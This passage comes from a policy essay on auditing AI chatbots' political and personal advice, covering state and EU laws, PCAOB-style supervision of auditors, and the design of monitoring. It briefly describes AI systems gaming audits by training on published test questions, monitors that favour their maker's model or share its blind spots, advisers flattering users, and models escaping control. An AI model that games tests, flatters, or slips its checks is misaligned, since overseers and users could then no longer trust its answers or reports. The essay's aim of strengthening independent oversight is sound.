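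The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without real human oversight. Slanted voting advice and bad relationship advice don't qualify. The part of the definition closest to personal advice is "theft by false pretense". It might cover an AI adviser that cheated its users out of more than $1 billion in one incident without real human oversight.

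Within those limits, the company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, although it can ban copying or insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The company then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The act guarantees state officials only the redacted version.

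The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids payments that depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty for a first violation is no more than the likely price of one AAL-2 audit.

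In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required audits of AI models, as Erikson notes. Under the state's new law, SB 813, audits are voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which may charge the companies they assess a market rate. A company may want an audit because a court can consider it, though not as conclusive proof, if someone sues over harm from the company's AI.

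SB 813 refers to the risks of AI in general, not only to catastrophes, so a company could volunteer for an audit of the political or personal advice its AI gives. But the public might never hear the result, because the law requires approved organisations to report each year on their methods and funding but not on what they found.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct "covered" AI audits, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses that term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 defines the term the same way, a newspaper could keep testing chatbots' voting advice without registering. Neither law requires anyone to audit that advice.

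The EU's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. Brundage and colleagues report that companies that sign it must arrange independent outside evaluations before and after release, as long as they can find qualified evaluators. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed. The code's list of major risks includes harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers. An evaluator could therefore test whether a model can sway an election. The definition probably would not cover a chatbot that slightly favours one party by accident, or one that flatters a user who is unhappy in his marriage.

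The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot would probably not qualify, because its maker can say it has no such intention. Even for systems that do qualify, the act will generally let the maker assess its own compliance.

The EU's Digital Services Act fits political advice best. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers how they handle risks to elections and public debate, and to people's physical and mental well-being. A stand-alone chatbot is covered only if the European Commission designates it as one of these services. But the Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in 2023, so their auditors already have grounds to examine the AI answers in search results. Google and Microsoft choose and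 pay these auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

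## Who checks the auditors, and who decides what counts as fair advice?

A voter who relies on an audit has to trust the auditor instead of the chatbot, which is an improvement only if others can test the auditor's work. Even an auditor who measures every answer correctly may judge them by a standard of fairness that half the voters reject.

### What outsiders need to see

Readers can check Liberties' figures because Liberties published its prompts and counts. To repeat the whole audit, a rival team would also need the dates, the model versions, every answer and the scoring rules. The team could then rescore the old answers to look for mistakes and collect new ones to see whether the findings hold.

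Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results. Otherwise an auditor could try many measures of slant and publish only the one that looked significant by chance.

Two ratings of Grok show how hard it can be to interpret a rival's result. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) ranked Grok the second least biased of 20 chatbots, based on an average of four measures: how closely a model's wording matched Democratic or Republican speeches in Congress, the leaning of its policy recommendations, its tone about 290 public figures, and its answers to three political quizzes. Later that year, the Stanford academic behind the Japanese audit and two colleagues showed Americans several models' answers to contested questions. These raters judged Grok the most left-leaning, according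 to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*.

The teams used different measures and probably different versions of Grok, so neither result refutes the other. Rozado accepts that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking. To find out why the results differ, a third team would have to test a single version of Grok with both teams' methods.

Rivals can't repeat an audit that relied on a company's private records. For these audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a second auditor the same access and publishing how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. They also want an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further specialist qualifications. Their example specialisms include cybersecurity and biosecurity, but not political science or the psychology of persuasion, so an accredited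 auditor might know little about judging advice. Qualifications also don't guarantee honesty, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat showed.

### The board that supervises accountants

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets.

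Before the PCAOB existed, accounting firms reviewed each other's work every three years. A private body oversaw these reviews, but it had no legal authority and the profession provided most of its funding, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. In December 2001, the energy company Enron went bankrupt after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. The next month, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that a rival firm, Deloitte & Touche, had examined 240 of Andersen's audits and given the firm good marks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*.

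CNN (2002) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had found what they considered major mistakes in such reviews. The final assessments had often ignored these mistakes. After an even larger fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress created the PCAOB in July 2002.

The best evidence that supervision helps comes from foreign auditors of companies listed in the US. Some governments blocked the PCAOB from inspecting these auditors, so researchers could compare those open to inspection with those that were not. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups had looked alike before inspections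 began, so some other difference between them is less likely to explain the results.

Two further studies support this. Defond and Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after inspectors reported more faults in this kind of audit. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, found that once inspection reports became public, non-US companies with inspected auditors increased their long-term debt by 11.5%. Lenders apparently trusted a company's accounts more when they could see that someone had checked its auditor.

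The PCAOB's recent inspection results are harder to interpret. Its inspectors look for audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with this fault fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that the latest fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Something must have changed, but the calculation can't show whether it was the audits or the inspections.

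The SEC had replaced all but one member of the board that supervises the auditors. It chose as chairman a man who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four firms (SEC, 2026), and cut the board's budget by 9.4%. In June, the board proposed to stop requiring the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

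None of this proves that anyone softened the reports. The CLS post calls it plausible that the board or the SEC removed some findings, but admits that this is speculation. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that two smaller firms had fault rates of 34% and 33% in the same year. Inspectors were evidently still finding faults, although they could have been lenient towards the biggest firms alone. The rate could also have changed because inspectors choose most audits by risk and may have inspected a different mix.

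Even a reliable fault rate would not show how many company accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the audit industry's own Center for Audit Quality, notes that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts.

Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the firms' challenges to draft reports confidential. A supervisor of AI auditors could avoid this problem by publishing each finding it dropped and the reason, with trade secrets removed. An outside team could also re-inspect a random sample of audits.

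### Secret questions

Full publication lets a company train its model to answer the test questions well and no others. Accountants face a similar problem. Large firms inspect their own audits, often predictably, and Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that staff concentrated their effort on the audits that ended up being inspected. At KPMG, senior staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect, then had colleagues revise the paperwork to hide weaknesses. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

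If auditors keep all their questions secret, however, nobody can tell whether the questions were fair. One compromise is to write 400 questions, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. A model that hasn't trained on the published questions should do about equally well on both halves. If a model passed 95% of the published questions but only 80% of the secret ones, the auditor could be confident that the gap wasn't due to chance, which would produce one that wide less than once in 10,000 attempts.

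Brundage and colleagues suggest adding canary data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test. They also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. That promise is hard to verify, because an auditor who tests ChatGPT has to send the questions to OpenAI's servers.

Secrecy can also be temporary. Before the test, the auditor could publish a short code calculated from the file of questions, which would change if anyone altered a word. After retiring the questions, the auditor could release them, and anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that they were the originals. Until then, a rival auditor could read them in confidence and say whether they were fair.

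### Who tests the second adviser?

Users of a second-opinion system trust it to notice what they can't, so it needs the same scrutiny as the adviser it checks. An outside team could give the system a realistic mix of manipulative and honest replies and publish how many of each it flagged. The system's owner shouldn't run the only test, because a company that sells warnings benefits when customers feel they need them, and a company that also makes the adviser has a reason to have the system flag less.

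Testers could check the monitor for favouritism by showing it identical replies labelled as coming from different companies' chatbots. An impartial monitor would flag the replies equally often, whatever the label. For products that merge several models' answers, testers could swap the labels in the same way to check whether the merging model favours answers from its own maker.

A monitor from an independent company may still run on the same model as the adviser it checks. A start-up might, for example, build its monitor on GPT and sell it to people who use ChatGPT. Because models often make the same mistakes, the monitor might miss the replies its customers want it to catch. Suppose it caught 80 of 100 manipulative replies from other companies' models but only 50 of 100 from ChatGPT. The combined catch rate would be 65%, which overstates how well the monitor works for ChatGPT users. Testers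 should therefore publish a separate rate for each adviser and repeat the test when the monitor's or the adviser's model changes.

### Where the checking can stop

Every new checker raises the question of who checks that one. Cost need not make this chain endless. Suppose each layer repeats a fraction *r* of the work below it, at the same cost per piece of work. The whole chain then costs

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

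times as much as the first audits alone. If each layer repeats a tenth of the work, the total is only 11% more, however many layers there are. If each repeated four-fifths, as the small number of AI audits might require at first, the total would be five times as much.

Adding auditors also stops being useful if they repeat each other's mistakes, as two who rely on the same LLM judge may do. It makes sense to stop when the next auditor would use the same methods and evidence as the last, or answer to the same people. Publishing the evidence then does more good, because a journalist or a rival company can search it for errors.

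When the evidence is private, auditors are harder to check, because the final checker has to be an institution the public can trust. In US accounting, politicians are the final check. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, and Congress can question both bodies. Politicians are less suited to be the final check on voting advice, because they are the candidates.

Brundage and colleagues propose an AI audit board whose members several governments could appoint and remove, with diverse funding sources and many seats for people from outside the AI and audit industries. These rules would make it harder for one government or company to capture the board, but they would not help its members agree on what political advice is fair. Giving the board the power to decide that would also make it a more tempting target for capture. The board should instead judge whether auditors measured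 honestly.

### One question, four standards

Suppose a voter who lives near a coal-fired power station asks a chatbot, "I want lower electricity bills, but I won't vote for anyone who would close the plant where my brother works. Who should I choose for governor?" The candidates are Adams, who promises to freeze prices and keep the plant open, and Baker, who promises to close it and buy cheaper power. Good studies consistently show that Baker's plan would save a typical household $120 a year and Adams's would save nothing.

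| Standard | The adviser's answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of sides | The best case for each plan, at equal length and in the same tone | Makes the weaker plan look as sound as the stronger one |
| Accuracy, whatever the tilt | Baker's plan would cut bills and Adams's would not | Relies on the adviser to decide which evidence is settled |
| Fidelity to the user's stated values | Adams, because he would keep the plant open | Depends on what she thought to mention, and can slide into flattery |
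| Refusal to advise | No recommendation, and a link to an official voter guide | Gives her no help with her choice |

An auditor who scored only accuracy would mark down the first answer, one who scored only balance would mark down the second, and one who compared her views with the candidates' positions would accept only the third.

The adviser can resolve part of this conflict by saying that Adams meets her condition about the plant, but that she shouldn't expect lower bills from him. That answer is accurate and respects her values. It also treats the sides equally, if equal treatment means applying the same rules to both rather than reaching the same verdict on both. An auditor could test this by swapping the candidates' party labels but not their plans, and checking that the answer stays the same, as it should.

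The disagreement is deeper when people dispute whether the evidence is settled. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, cites research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias. Metaxa and Engler infer that removing the bias could make models less truthful. But someone has to choose which statements count as true in that training, and a slanted choice could produce the same bias.

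Too much neutrality can be absurd. Free Systems reports that in February 2024, when a user asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's posting of memes had harmed society more, Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Rozado wants AI systems to stick to the facts and stay neutral between lawful views about values. This would work well for the voter's question, where the savings are a matter of fact and the importance of her brother's job is a matter of values. It would work less well on abortion or immigration, where people often disagree about which parts of the argument are factual.

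### Who should choose?

The US government's order on AI purchasing calls for both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which can conflict, as the power station example shows. There is a reasonable case for the order, since public agencies serve people of every party and any buyer can turn down a product that might slant its work. But Free Systems objects that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. Vague rules increase that risk. A company that sells the same model to the government and the public has a reason to remove anything that might annoy the officials who award contracts, and voters would not know what had been removed.

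Metaxa and Engler call the order "misguided and harmful". They also report a warning that future laws could stop chatbots from giving information about reproductive rights. Rules meant to ensure balance can also limit the information people receive. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required US broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Free Systems notes that many people believe stations responded by avoiding such issues. A chatbot company under a similar rule might refuse to discuss candidates.

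Competition between openly different models would spare governments from having to define fairness. Free Systems describes this as one possible future and compares it with the American press of 1870, when almost 90% of urban daily papers that covered politics advertised their link to a party. Readers of those papers at least knew which side they were reading. Rozado warns that people might choose the AI that agrees with them and become more polarised. In the Free Systems survey, however, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. That is mildly reassuring, but people may choose differently outside a survey, when an adviser flatters them. Rival advisers also offer little protection to someone who consults only one, or on issues where most of them lean the same way.

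AI companies already choose their own standards. Metaxa and Engler report that Anthropic aims for even-handedness and OpenAI for objectivity, while Meta wants its models to present both sides of an issue. The companies' tests are cheap to repeat, and Anthropic has published the code for its own, so outsiders can run it with a different judge. Free Systems mainly objects that Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models to grade the answers. Its survey also found that AI ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans. Asking the public keeps companies from grading themselves, but people may mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, so public ratings can't replace a check on accuracy.

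Metaxa and Engler argue that people need a permanent public record of what chatbots say, whatever standard they prefer. Their project, AI Watchman, sends models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025, its results indicated that GPT-4.1 had begun to refuse more requests about Israel. A month later, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to normal within a week. A single audit would probably have missed both changes.

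Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the data can't prove what caused the changes. False alarms are another problem. A system that tested 300 topics a week at the 5% significance level would flag about 15 unchanged topics for each chatbot, so researchers would need to confirm a brief rise before blaming a company for it.

Permanent monitoring would also be expensive. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. With 20 repeats, 300 topics and five chatbots, a monitor would collect 30,000 answers a week, or about 1.6 million a year, in a single language. Metaxa and Engler want foundations and universities to share the infrastructure, AI companies to offer cheaper access, and a future US administration to pay for some of the research. They also want laws to protect researchers, because some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage similar work. Public money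 would bring back the risk of political capture, so the archive should have several funders, and anyone should be able to copy its data.

Such a record would let auditors score the same answers by all four standards instead of choosing one for everybody. Each company could state in advance which standard its chatbot follows, and auditors could report whether it does. Free Systems similarly proposes that outside bodies verify how clearly companies explain their choices, without dictating what counts as truth. A company could still pass by openly declaring a poor standard. Auditors should therefore also require every company to meet certain minimums, including correct voting deadlines and no hidden sponsor, whatever standard it declares.
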